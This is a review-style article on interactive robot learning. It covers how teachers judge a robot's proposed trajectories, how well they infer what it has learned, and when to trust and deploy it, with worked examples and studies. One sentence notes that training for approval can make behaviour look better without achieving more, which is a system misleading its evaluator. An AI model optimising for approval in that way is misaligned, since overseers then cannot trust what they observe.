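# Judging a Robot's Proposals: Can a Teacher Learn What the Robot Knows and When to Trust It?

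## How a person teaches a robot by judging its proposals

In interactive robot learning, a robot learns or adjusts a skill while a person watches and responds to what it does. In one common version, the robot shows some behaviour and the person judges it, without ever performing the task. A learning program then changes the robot's later behaviour to suit the judgement.

A robot arm might have to learn to stack clean dishes in a kitchen cupboard. It shows a person two trajectories, which are complete movements from start to finish. In trajectory A, the arm moves quickly and releases the plate a few centimetres above the stack. In trajectory B, it moves more slowly and lowers the plate until it touches the one beneath. Asked which is better, the person picks B, and the arm shows another pair.

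The arm learns from this exchange. The person may learn something too, having seen two samples of what the arm might do, and must eventually decide whether to leave it alone with the dishes. Even if a series of such exchanges teaches the arm to stack, it may not give the person good grounds for that decision.

### One round of the loop

A proposal is a behaviour the robot puts forward, which can be a single action, a whole trajectory or, as here, a pair to compare. The person who judges it is the teacher (or supervisor, once the robot is doing its job), and the teacher's response is a verdict. Verdicts change the robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy as a mapping from states to actions. Here, it maps the current positions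 of the arm, plate and stack to the next movement. Teachers can rarely inspect that mapping, but they see the movements it produces.

How does the single answer "B" change a policy? In the preference-based methods that Habibian and colleagues survey, the program first estimates a reward function, a formula that should score behaviour as the teacher would, and then searches for behaviour that scores well. A toy version has one unknown. Suppose the arm scores each trajectory as

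$$R = w \times \text{gentleness} + (1 - w) \times \text{speed}$$

with both qualities on a scale from 0 to 1, and with $w$ standing for the importance the teacher attaches to gentleness. Say A has gentleness 0.3 and speed 0.9, while B has gentleness 0.8 and speed 0.5. B then outscores A only when $w$ is above about 0.44, so the teacher's choice removes nearly half of the possible values. (Practical programs allow for slips, and make the low values less likely instead of striking them out.)

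The next proposal shows the result. The arm might now lower the plate gently in both trajectories, but put the large plates at the bottom in one and on top in the other. A teacher who sees that pair will probably conclude that the arm has learned not to drop plates but has not yet learned how to order them. The teacher then gives another verdict, the robot updates again, and the cycle repeats until someone ends it.

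### Forms of verdict

Instead of choosing from a pair, a teacher can give a motion a score. Habibian and colleagues describe a scheme in which a motion might earn 0 for hitting an obstacle and 1 for finishing the task. The coarsest score is plain approval or rejection. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues class both as "evaluation" in their 2025 manuscript, *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*. They consider evaluations simple to give and easy to combine with a robot's own practice. But a thumbs-down does not show the robot what to do instead, and the same movement can get different scores from different people, or from one person whose attention has wandered.

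Comparisons partly avoid this problem, because people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to use an absolute scale consistently. But a comparison doesn't show whether either option is good. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that supports walking, which offers its user two bad gaits. The user struggles to rank them, and a ranking would not reveal that both are bad. This matters when deciding whether to let a robot work alone, because a teacher could carefully answer fifty comparisons without ever saying that the arm stacks dishes well enough.

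When a teacher corrects a robot, they change its behaviour as well as judging it, for example by pushing the arm closer to the stack. Corrections are efficient for small adjustments, but the teacher has to notice the error and know how to fix it. Nobody can steer all the joints of a robot arm perfectly by hand, so several methods in Habibian and colleagues' survey treat a push as an improvement on what the arm was doing rather than a demonstration of the ideal motion.

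All of these differ from demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task, either by guiding the arm or on video, and the robot imitates. Demonstrations are concrete and suit complex tasks, but they require a teacher who can do the task, and they cover only the situations the teacher showed. Often they are all collected before training begins, and training then runs offline, with nobody watching. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, explain that a problem with this is covariate shift, which means that the situations a policy meets when it runs differ from those in its training data. If every demonstration starts with the plate level in the gripper, a plate that slips by a few degrees puts the arm in a situation no demonstration covers. Its next movement may be poor, and may lead to a situation even less like the demonstrations.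 In interactive imitation learning, the robot starts from demonstrations, then runs its policy while a person corrects mistakes as they happen, so the new data come from situations the policy itself brings about.

Another problem with offline training is that a teacher who has recorded thirty demonstrations knows which examples the robot was given but has no evidence yet of what it learned from them.

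Who starts the exchange also matters. Baraka and colleagues distinguish human-driven teaching, where the person steps in when they see fit, from robot-driven teaching, where the robot requests help, and from hybrids of the two. With robot-driven teaching, the person doesn't have to watch constantly. However, if a robot arm requests help only when it estimates that its uncertainty is high, the teacher may take the absence of requests as a sign of competence, and that inference is only as reliable as the robot's estimate.

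### Information in both directions

The robot learns from the teacher's verdicts, and the teacher learns about the robot from its proposals. The teacher uses the proposals to form a mental model, which is their beliefs about what the robot has learned and how it will behave. Transparency here means the degree to which this exchange makes the teacher's mental model match the robot's policy. Displaying the arm's internal numbers therefore adds no transparency if the teacher's beliefs stay the same or become less accurate.

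Habibian and colleagues distinguish implicit communication, in which the teacher infers what the robot has learned from its behaviour, from explicit communication, in which designers extract a signal for the purpose, such as a sentence that explains a choice or a picture of where the robot is unsure. Judging proposals belongs to the implicit kind. The behaviour can be felt as well as seen, so a teacher who pushes the arm towards the stack and feels it push back may gather that the robot has misunderstood the task. Timing also matters, because the teacher can see what a correction did if the arm updates after each one, but not if it saves up twenty and learns from them together.

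There are good reasons to doubt that the return channel, from robot to teacher, works as well as the forward one. In their review, Habibian and colleagues describe it as a side effect of methods that mostly aim at efficient learning. The program that picks the dish arm's next pair normally looks for the question whose answer will teach the robot most, which may not be the question that shows the teacher most about what the robot has learned. The teacher may also misinterpret what they see. The review notes that people who have corrected a mistake expect not to see it again. Some methods meet this expectation by adjusting the policy in the whole region around a correction, but with other methods the teacher may be wrong.

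And the teacher sees a small sample. Ten pairs of plate movements leave out the gravy boat.

### Knowledge, trust and deserved trust

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that supplies much of the standard vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, in this case walking out of the kitchen while the arm works. Lee and See separate the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances permit. Reliance is therefore imperfect evidence of trust, since a person may not use a machine they trust because switching it on takes more effort than it saves, or may rely on one they distrust because they are too busy to do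 anything else.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") falls short of them. Lee and See add two refinements that apply well to teaching. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. A teacher has poor resolution if their confidence barely changes when the arm improves from breaking one plate in five to one in five hundred. Functional specificity is how much trust distinguishes between a machine's functions. For example, a person might trust the arm with plates but not with wine glasses.

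Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the teacher knows what the robot has learned, whether the teacher trusts it, and whether it deserves that trust. Most combinations of answers are possible. A teacher who has watched the arm put away forty dinner plates without chipping one may trust it entirely and have no idea what it does with a bowl. Another may know exactly how it mishandles bowls and trust it very little, and so have both knowledge and calibrated trust. A buyer who has never seen the arm move but has accurate results from a thousand test runs can trust it about as much as it deserves, with hardly any mental model of it. Measurements can also confuse these questions. Habibian and colleagues cite questionnaire items such as "I could tell what the robot had learned", which measures how well informed a teacher feels. Checking whether the teacher is right requires comparing the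 teacher's beliefs with the robot's policy.

Whether the robot deserves trust depends on its behaviour. One way to measure how far that behaviour falls short is regret, the difference in value between the behaviour the person wants and the behaviour the robot has learned. If the teacher's true $w$ in the toy formula is 0.8, a new trajectory C that is very slow and very careful, with gentleness 1.0 and speed 0.2, is worth 0.84 to the teacher, while B is worth 0.74. An arm that has settled on $w = 0.5$, which is consistent with the teacher's earlier answer, will choose B, and its regret is 0.10. Once its estimate passes 0.6, it chooses C and its regret drops to zero, even though the estimate may still be well off. This is why researchers look at the robot's behaviour as well as how close the learned numbers are to the right ones.

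Low regret is different from readiness, which means that the policy meets a stated performance standard under the conditions of use. For the dish arm, the standard might be no more than one breakage in a thousand with this household's crockery and lighting. A household with plastic plates could accept a worse arm. Without a standard, "ready" has no definite meaning, and two people may disagree about whether the robot is ready even though they agree about how well it performs.

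The deployment decision is the choice to stop teaching and let the robot act without approval of each action. It can go right in two ways and wrong in two:

| | Teacher deploys the robot | Teacher keeps teaching |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot is ready** | The arm does the job and the teacher's time is free | Undertrust: the teacher goes on judging proposals to no purpose |
| **Robot is not ready** | Overtrust: broken dishes, or an injured person | Teaching continues where the arm still needs it |

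Lee and See give examples of overtrust and undertrust in older machines. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of automation. With the dish arm, overtrust is a safety risk, while undertrust does little more than waste time. In other machines, undertrust can also reduce safety. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, point out that a driver who distrusts an automated car may keep hold of the wheel when the automation would have driven more safely.

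The table also simplifies deployment into a yes-or-no choice. A household can deploy the arm for plates now and for glasses a month later, and Lee and See note that reliance usually comes in degrees.

### Where the idea came from

Robots had learned from human demonstrations for years before anyone paid much attention to what the teacher was thinking. In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) argued that robots in homes would have to learn from ordinary people, and that designers should model this on how children learn from adults. A good instructor keeps a mental model of what the learner has understood and adjusts the lesson accordingly, and the learner helps by showing confusion, attention or understanding. Thomaz and her supervisor, Cynthia Breazeal, then used a computer game and a robot to test whether people treat a machine learner this way.

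Thomaz also listed the jobs that an expert does behind the scenes in standard machine learning. The expert collects the examples, chooses which features of the world the program will consider, defines the reward and decides when learning is done. That last job is close to deciding when to deploy the robot. If an ordinary person teaches the robot, some of those jobs pass to someone who has no training in them and whose main evidence is what the robot has shown.

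Baraka and colleagues make the modern case for this approach in a field that has moved towards very large recorded datasets. They define human-interactive robot learning by four conditions: at least one robot interacts with at least one person, the robot's performance improves as a result, the person's actions influence the robot, and the robot's actions influence the person's input. The last condition excludes much of what people call learning from humans. Offline training on recorded demonstrations does not meet it, because a recording cannot respond to the robot.

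Baraka and colleagues argue that interaction should need less data, since a person can supply knowledge of the task directly. It should also fit the robot to individual preferences and make exploration safer, since a person can prevent a catastrophe. They add that leading language models train on trillions of samples, and a robot recording at 30 frames a second would need over a thousand years to approach that number. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because ten thousand robots recording around the clock would collect a trillion frames in about six weeks. Baraka and colleagues concede that a large enough population of robots may get there, though the first ones will have to manage without that much data. The argument from preference looks stronger, because no amount of data from other kitchens can show how a particular household wants its dishes stacked.

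They offer a research agenda with hypothetical use cases, and they acknowledge the obstacles. Early work treated the teacher as an oracle who was always present, never wrong and never tired. One open problem they name is how human and robot can form compatible models of each other, so that the person has an accurate idea of the robot's abilities and can base their trust on it.

### What could settle the matter

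Researchers use formal models and simulations to work out how much a teacher could in principle infer from a series of proposals, given an assumption about how teachers reason. Only experiments with people can test that assumption. In these experiments, participants teach a robot and then predict its behaviour, report how much they trust it or decide whether to let it run. Most of the experiments take place in laboratories, with little at stake.

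In a statistical test, engineers run the policy many times and work out which failure rates are compatible with the results, without measuring the teacher's beliefs. This is direct evidence of whether the robot deserves trust, as long as the conditions of use resemble those of the test. One clear, documented case of a misled evaluator is enough to prove that training for approval can make behaviour look better without making it achieve more, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. Observations of robots and software agents in daily use involve real stakes that laboratory studies lack, but they rarely allow a fair comparison, because people choose which systems to supervise closely.

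## Models and simulations of what a proposal tells the teacher

When a robot asks a person to choose between two movements, the way it picks the two affects what the person can learn about the robot. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) built a mathematical model of how the robot learns from the answers and how a teacher might infer from its questions what it has learned. Each question proposes two or more trajectories to compare. They then used the model to choose questions that help the teacher as well as the robot.

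### Summarising what the robot has learned

Their running example is an arm that puts away dishes. Suppose two features describe each trajectory. Stacking distance is how far from the stack the dish ends up, and height is how far above the table the arm carries it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The model assumes that the person values a trajectory $\xi$ as a weighted sum of its features:

$$R(\xi,\theta)=\theta\cdot f(\xi),\qquad \|\theta\|=1$$

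The vector $f(\xi)$ holds the features and $\theta$ holds the weights. Someone who wants the arm to keep dishes low has a negative weight on height. The vector $\theta$ has length 1 because doubling every weight would not change which trajectory scores best.

The robot estimates $\theta$ by storing a belief, which is a probability distribution over all the weights the person might have, and updating it after each answer.

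A teacher can't take in a whole distribution, so the model uses a summary of it. For each $\theta$, the program finds the trajectory that scores best, $\xi_\theta$, and records its features. It then takes the mean and the standard deviation (the "spread") of those features, giving more weight to the more probable values of $\theta$:

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}\,[f(\xi_\theta)],\qquad \sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}\,[f(\xi_\theta)],\qquad z^*=(\mu,\sigma)$$

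So $z^*$ describes what the arm would do if someone deployed it now, and how much that behaviour depends on what it hasn't learned yet. An arm that has learned to stack but not how high to carry the dishes might have a mean of (0, 0.5) and a spread of (0, 0.3), where the first number in each pair is for stacking distance and the second is for carrying height.

Summarising behaviour instead of weights makes sense, because a teacher does not need to distinguish two sets of weights that lead to the same movement. But the summary loses some detail. If the belief is split evenly between carrying plates at 0.2 and at 0.8, the mean is 0.5, a height at which the arm would never carry anything.

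### How the teacher in the model interprets a question

The teacher sees the questions but not $z^*$. In the model they have a belief of their own, $b_H(z)$, about what the robot may have learned, and they base it on the last $k$ questions, numbered here from $Q_1$ to $Q_k$:

$$b_H(z)\;\propto\; P(z)\times P(Q_1\mid z)\times\cdots\times P(Q_k\mid z)$$

$P(z)$ is what the teacher believed beforehand, and $P(Q\mid z)$ is how likely they think a robot that had learned $z$ would be to ask question $Q$. For this likelihood, Habibian and colleagues propose

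$$P(Q\mid z)\;\propto\;\exp\{-\|(\mu_Q,\sigma_Q)-z\|^2\}$$

where $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and spread of the features across the trajectories in the question. The teacher, in other words, expects questions to resemble what the robot has learned. When both trajectories agree on a feature, the teacher concludes that the robot is sure of it, and when they differ, that it is unsure.

The teacher in this model assumes, rather simplistically, that the robot learned nothing during the last $k$ questions, so they ignore their own answers. A real person who has chosen the lower trajectory five times in a row presumably expects the arm to have learned something. The later review by Habibian and colleagues reports this expectation in people who have corrected a mistake. The modeled teacher also doesn't know how the program selects its questions. Someone who knew that the questions were chosen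 to get the most useful answers might discount differences that a naive observer would take as signs of confusion.

### A worked example

Suppose the teacher considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under hypothesis A, the arm knows how to stack but not how high to carry, so the mean is (0, 0.5) and the spread is (0, 0.3). Under hypothesis B, it is unsure of both, so the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the spread is (0.3, 0.3). Hypothesis A is true. The arm asks three questions of the same kind, and the teacher remembers all three.

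| Trajectories in each question | Mean | Spread | Squared distance from A | Squared distance from B | Belief in A after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stack; heights 0.2 and 0.8 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.735 |
| Stacking distances 0 and 1; heights 0.2 and 0.8 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If both trajectories stack the dish, the question matches A exactly. It differs from B by 0.5 in the mean stacking distance and 0.3 in the spread, for a total squared difference of $0.5^2+0.3^2=0.34$. Each such question therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.34}$, or about 1.4. Three questions multiply the odds by $e^{1.02}\approx 2.77$, which raises the teacher's belief in A from 0.5 to $2.77/3.77\approx 0.735$.

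If stacking distance varies too, each question is closer to B by $0.50-0.04=0.46$. After three questions, the odds on A are $e^{-1.38}\approx 0.25$, and the teacher's belief in A falls to about 0.20. The teacher thinks the arm has probably not learned to stack, although it has. Height has no effect in either case, because the two hypotheses do not differ on it.

These figures leave out the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible questions add up to 1. This constant can differ between A and B. If the robot could ask only the two kinds of question in the table, including the constant would change the results to 0.76 and 0.22. The choice of units matters much more, because on a scale from 0 to 10 every squared distance would be a hundred times larger, and a single question would make the teacher almost certain. The example shows which way a question shifts the teacher's belief,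 but the size of the shift depends on the chosen scale.

### Revealing questions, informative questions and a mixture

A revealing question is the one that most increases the teacher's belief in the truth:

$$Q_{\text{reveal}}=\arg\max_Q\; b_H(z^*)$$

For a pair of trajectories, the mean is the midpoint and the spread is half the gap. To match $z^*$, the arm should therefore show two trajectories that lie one standard deviation on either side of its average behaviour. Under hypothesis A, both trajectories would stack, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8.

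Exaggeration can be even more revealing, because the teacher is comparing hypotheses. Suppose the alternative to A is an arm that is sure of everything, with the same mean and a spread of (0, 0). Three questions with heights of 0.2 and 0.8 raise the teacher's belief in A to 0.57, while three with heights of 0 and 1 raise it to 0.65, even though those heights match A less well. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* describes a robot that exaggerates the difference in height to make clear that it is unsure about height.

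An informative question is the one whose answer should tell the robot most about $\theta$. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average drop in the entropy $H$ (the uncertainty, measured in bits) of the robot's belief:

$$Q_{\text{info}}=\arg\max_Q\; \big(H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_q[H(\theta\mid q,Q)]\big)$$

An error-free answer about a pair provides the most information, one bit, when it rules out exactly half of the belief. The earlier choice between the fast plate movement and the gentle one divided the possible values of $w$ at 0.44, so it provided about 0.99 bits if every value was equally likely beforehand.

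This formula does not discourage the robot from varying a feature it has already learned. In Habibian and colleagues' example, the most informative question about height pairs a trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and so never stacks them. The robot can interpret the answer because it already knows how much the teacher cares about stacking. But to the teacher, the robot appears not to know where the dishes go.

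The combined rule adds the two aims together:

$$Q_{\text{both}}=\arg\max_Q\;\big(\text{information gain}+\lambda\, b_H(z^*)\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher's accuracy counts relative to the bits the robot gains. Suppose the question varying both features gives the robot 0.9 bits and the question varying height alone gives it 0.7. With equal priors and a memory of one question, these questions leave the teacher's belief in A at 0.39 and 0.58, respectively. At $\lambda=1$, the totals are nearly equal, at 1.29 and 1.28. At $\lambda=2$, they are 1.67 and 1.87, so the robot asks about height alone.

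Keeping the teacher informed may interfere less with the robot's learning than an extreme case from Habibian and colleagues suggests. They describe a question that is revealing to the teacher but useless to the robot. Both trajectories move up and down but have the same average height, so choosing between them gives no information about the preferred height. This example does not fit their formula well. If the feature is average height, the pair has a spread of zero and looks like a question from a robot that is sure about height. The formula ranks a pair with clearly different heights higher, and the answer to that question would teach the robot something.

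Losey reports a game-theoretic analysis in which communication is not worthwhile if it could improve performance only negligibly or if the person struggles to understand the signal.

### What happened in simulation

Habibian and colleagues compared four robots in two simulated tasks. In one task, a robot arm had to learn how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. In the other, a car had to learn preferences about speed, distance from obstacles and position in the lane. One robot chose its questions at random, one chose them only to gain information, one chose them only to reveal what it had learned, and one used the combined rule with $\lambda=1$ and $k=3$. Each of 100 simulated users had randomly drawn preferences and answered 20 questions.

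The users chose one of two trajectories or answered "I don't know", which they did more often the closer the trajectories' rewards were. The formula for their answers gives "I don't know" 46% of the time when the rewards are equal and about 4% of the time when they differ by 4.

Users found out no more about the robot's learning from informative questions than from random ones. They found out a lot from revealing questions, but the robot learned no faster from those than from random ones. With the combined rule, the robot's regret fell about as quickly as with informative questions, and users' picture of the robot was about as accurate as with purely revealing questions. Users also answered "I don't know" slightly less often with the combined rule than with informative questions, although both kinds of question became harder over time.

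Habibian and colleagues varied $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two aims, from 0.5 to 1,000. Higher values favoured the user's learning and lower ones favoured the robot's, but even at 0.5 the questions revealed more than purely informative ones. Users who remembered only the last question never improved their estimate of what the robot knew, whereas a memory of three questions was enough to reach the accuracy achieved with purely revealing questions. The worked example suggests why remembering one question is not enough. A single well-matched question raises the belief in A only to 0.58, and a user with $k=1$ starts afresh each time.

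However, the simulated users follow the model that the simulation is supposed to test. They interpret questions with the same formula that the revealing robot uses to select them, so that robot was almost certain to inform them. The poor results for informative questions also depend on the formula. A user who interpreted those questions as attempts to gather information might have found them quite revealing.

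The result about learning speed is more reliable, because regret depends on how users answer, not on what they infer about the robot, and the simulations use a standard formula for those answers. They are therefore decent evidence that a robot can ask only questions that look sensible to a teacher without learning much more slowly. Experiments are needed to find out whether real teachers then understand the robot, and the same paper tests this with online surveys and two in-person studies using a real robot arm.

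### Putting the uncertainty into words

A robot can also name the features it is unsure about, so the teacher doesn't have to infer them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines such a statement with better-aimed informative questions. The robot starts from demonstrations, in which people tend to attend to some features and neglect others. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee might steer it around the laptop but forget to keep it away from a person sitting nearby. The robot first estimates which features the teacher neglected. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the other relevant features, discards what they seemed to show about the neglected ones, and assumes that features unrelated to the task have weights near zero.

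Almost all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual information-gain rule selects questions about them without further instruction. Before each set of questions, the robot also names these features and asks the person to concentrate on them.

In simulations of two arm tasks, the corrected starting belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, measured by the true reward of the trajectories the robot rated best. Adding the spoken-style explanation had a more mixed effect, since an explanation can help the teacher understand the robot but make the teacher's answers less useful. When the simulated teacher had neglected just one feature, performance peaked early and then declined. These teachers followed the instruction exactly and judged only that feature, so the robot learned nothing more about how to weigh it against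 the others.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people. Explanations improved what the robot learned, and participants gave higher ratings for how well they understood the purpose of the questions. The ratings measure how well informed people felt, and the study did not compare their beliefs with the robot's. The researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features. In ordinary use the program would have to estimate the list, and it would present any mistakes to the teacher as plain statements about what the robot doesn't know. A teacher would probably find these statements harder to doubt than an odd pair of trajectories.

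### Do the questions become purely revealing?

Habibian and colleagues claim to prove (Proposition 1) that, under the combined rule, the robot's questions converge in the long run towards purely revealing ones if the person's preferences stay fixed and every answer agrees with them. This would be convenient, because the robot would gather information at first and then show the teacher what it had learned just as the decision about deployment came up.

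The proof relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which any particular question can add less the more the robot has already learned. Habibian and colleagues conclude from this that information gain falls to zero, which leaves only the term for the teacher's belief.

But the conclusion needs a further assumption. Diminishing returns limit the value of a particular question that the robot saves for later, but the robot can construct a new one. If it has a finite set of questions and the answers contain no errors, the total information available is finite, so the gain from each round must eventually dwindle and the argument works. It also works if the list of possible preferences is finite. The model meets neither condition, because its $\theta$ is continuous and the paper describes the set of possible questions as infinite.

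The toy formula with one unknown weight $w$ shows what can go wrong. The teacher's choice of the gentler movement left the values of $w$ between 0.44 and 1. The arm can split this range at its midpoint, 0.72, by offering a trajectory that gains 0.28 in gentleness and loses 0.72 in speed compared with the alternative. Either answer rules out half the range, and each later question can halve what remains. The hundredth such question yields one bit of information, the same as the first.

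*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) proved this for any number of features. In its model, the information from a question depends on how the question divides the current belief, not on earlier answers. If the person makes no errors, a question with $m$ options yields at most $\log_2 m$ bits, so a pair can always yield one bit if the robot can construct any options it likes. Errors reduce this amount, but if the person answers at random one time in five, the best pair still yields about 0.53 bits every time. *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (2016) similarly showed that questions that halve the remaining probability achieve the largest possible reduction in uncertainty over any number of rounds.

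The proof of Proposition 1 has a gap, but its conclusion may still be roughly right. A teacher who never makes mistakes can choose correctly between two almost identical trajectories. Late in training, the arm could show two movements that are both very close to its learned behaviour and still divide its belief in half. Such a question would be both informative and revealing, so the robot would not have to give up either aim.

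The other reason is that real teachers can't make such fine distinctions. Pallone and colleagues assume that a person is as likely to err on an easy choice as on a close one, but the simulated users of Habibian and colleagues err more often when the rewards are close. With errors of this second kind, the information gain from a simple choice between two options is at most about $0.18\,s^2$ bits once $s$ is small, where $s$ is the robot's uncertainty (as a standard deviation) about the difference in reward. If that uncertainty shrinks tenfold, this bound shrinks a hundredfold. The robot can't compensate by making the options ever more different, because trajectories have limited features, so the gain does tend to zero. The proof assumes error-free answers, but its conclusion would hold because of these errors.

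Limits of this kind are of little use for predicting what happens in a session of ten or twenty questions. Merker and colleagues drew their simulated questions from a finite bank of 30,000 trajectories, which allows up to about 450 million pairs. Unlimited information may also be unnecessary. In the toy example, regret reached zero once the estimate of $w$ passed 0.6, so asking more questions to estimate $w$ to the third decimal place would waste the teacher's time.

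### Inferring the teacher's expectations from their verdicts

Verdicts may also be evidence of the teacher's mental model of the robot. If people judge a movement against what they expected, their verdicts depend on what they thought the robot had learned.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge this way. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green ones. They rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same tolerable route. Ratings of the first step in that round depended on how the dog had behaved before. They averaged 9.8 among people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 among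 those whose dog had behaved tolerably and −10.8 among those whose dog had behaved well.

Earlier algorithms had assumed otherwise. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts TAMER, which treats feedback as a judgement of the action against a fixed ideal, with COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues introduced. COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

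$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following the policy $\pi$ from situation $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average. As the robot adopts a good action, the action's advantage shrinks to zero. This would explain why trainers praise less as training goes on, although fatigue could also explain it.

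*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended this idea to deep neural networks, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) contains a proof that a version of the algorithm converges if the feedback equals the advantage of the robot's current policy. But the teacher can't see that policy and, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, has to estimate it from the robot's actions, so the $\pi$ behind a verdict is the teacher's mental model of the policy. The convergence proof in effect assumes that this mental model is already correct.

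The robot could estimate that mental model by running the equation backwards. Suppose a careless plate movement is worth 0.2 to the teacher, an acceptable one 0.6 and a perfect one 1.0. A teacher who thinks the arm is careless with probability $p$ and otherwise perfect expects a value of $1-0.8p$, so the verdict on an acceptable movement should be $0.6-(1-0.8p)=0.8p-0.4$. A verdict of 0.24 implies $p=0.8$. If the arm's policy is now careless only one time in ten, the teacher's mental model is badly out of date, and the arm could respond by showing what it has learned.

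To infer the teacher's expectations from a verdict, the robot has to know what the movements are worth to the teacher, which is usually what it is trying to learn. A harsh verdict may also come from high standards as easily as from high expectations. Having the teacher judge the same movement at several points in training would help to separate the two. The 2019 paper records feedback only as −1, 0 or 1, which could show whether a movement beat the teacher's expectations but not by how much. A choice between two complete trajectories, the kind of comparison at the centre of the Habibian model, reveals the least about what the teacher expected, because the expectation counts equally against both trajectories and cancels out.

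The dog experiment doesn't fit the equation closely either. People who had watched two tolerable rounds should have scored the third near zero, since it was what they had reason to expect, but they gave it −18.3. They were even harsher than people whose dog had got worse, though that difference was not statistically significant. Expectations influence verdicts, but something else does too, perhaps irritation at a dog that isn't improving.

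Losey's group trains a robot's feedback signals, such as the vibrations of a wristband, to maximise the mutual information between the teacher's actions and the robot's learned parameters. They reason that people should teach differently depending on what the robot has learned. The method requires no particular equation and no assumption about what a given verdict means. However, high mutual information doesn't show that the teacher understands the signals, because a teacher who always took a vibration for confidence when it meant doubt would produce just as much of it as one who read the vibration correctly.

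## Experiments on what teachers believe the robot has learned

Few experiments record both what a teacher believes and what the robot has learned. Some researchers infer people's beliefs from how they change their teaching. Others ask people how well they understood the robot but don't check whether they did. The experiments that compare people's beliefs with what the robot has learned are mostly small. In them, people understood a robot's movements and plain statements fairly well but often misread its gestures and glances.

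### What people notice while training a learner

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a computer game, to bake a cake. Players could only send positive or negative messages with the mouse, about either the whole situation or one object, such as the bowl. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation.

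Many players started with a wrong idea of how Sophie learned. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. The program could not use hints and treated a message about an object like any other message. Many players worked this out. They used object messages early in the game but later stopped, and said in interviews that these messages didn't seem to work. Many also described Sophie as improving in jumps, which is how Q-learning looks to an observer, because new estimates often have no visible effect until the learner fails and starts again.

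So people can correct some of their beliefs about a learner just by watching it. But these beliefs were about how Sophie learned, and Thomaz and colleagues did not test whether players knew what Sophie had learned at any given moment. Some players may also have recognised the algorithm, since they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average.

Thomaz and colleagues also inferred a change in belief from the number of messages. Players sent more messages per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they had realised that feedback helped. This is hard to reconcile with the advantage equation behind COACH, which implies that people should praise a good action less once the learner has adopted it. Perhaps both effects exist and the first was stronger here. Either way, it is hard to infer a teacher's beliefs from how often they send feedback.

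### Questions in gestures

In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz asked teachers directly what they believed the robot had learned. The robot, Simon, had a head, arms and light-up ears. It had to learn four patterns, each made of two coloured paper shapes. A "snowman", for example, was a small circle above a large one. The teacher laid out two shapes and either told Simon whether they made a snowman or asked Simon whether they did.

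After each example, Simon found the change to the pattern that its remaining hypotheses disagreed about most, and asked about it without words. It pointed at the shape it wanted to replace, looked at a group of other shapes and lit its ears in the colour of the piece it wanted. In principle, each question showed the teacher where Simon was unsure.

Five of the seven people who saw the gestures misread them. One misreading was that red ears meant anger. These five understood that Simon needed more examples but not which ones. About 30% of the examples they gave contained nothing new for Simon, compared with 16% for two other people whose Simon did not make the gestures. The five also took 32 minutes on average, compared with 22 for everyone else. Chao and colleagues suspect that the gestures discouraged people from keeping track of their own examples, because Simon seemed to be doing it for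 them.

Afterwards, each teacher estimated what percentage of each pattern Simon would recognise. Chao and colleagues compared these estimates with Simon's accuracy on all 552 possible pairs of shapes. They found no correlation for eight of the nine teachers. Some teachers estimated 50% for a pattern that Simon had learned perfectly.

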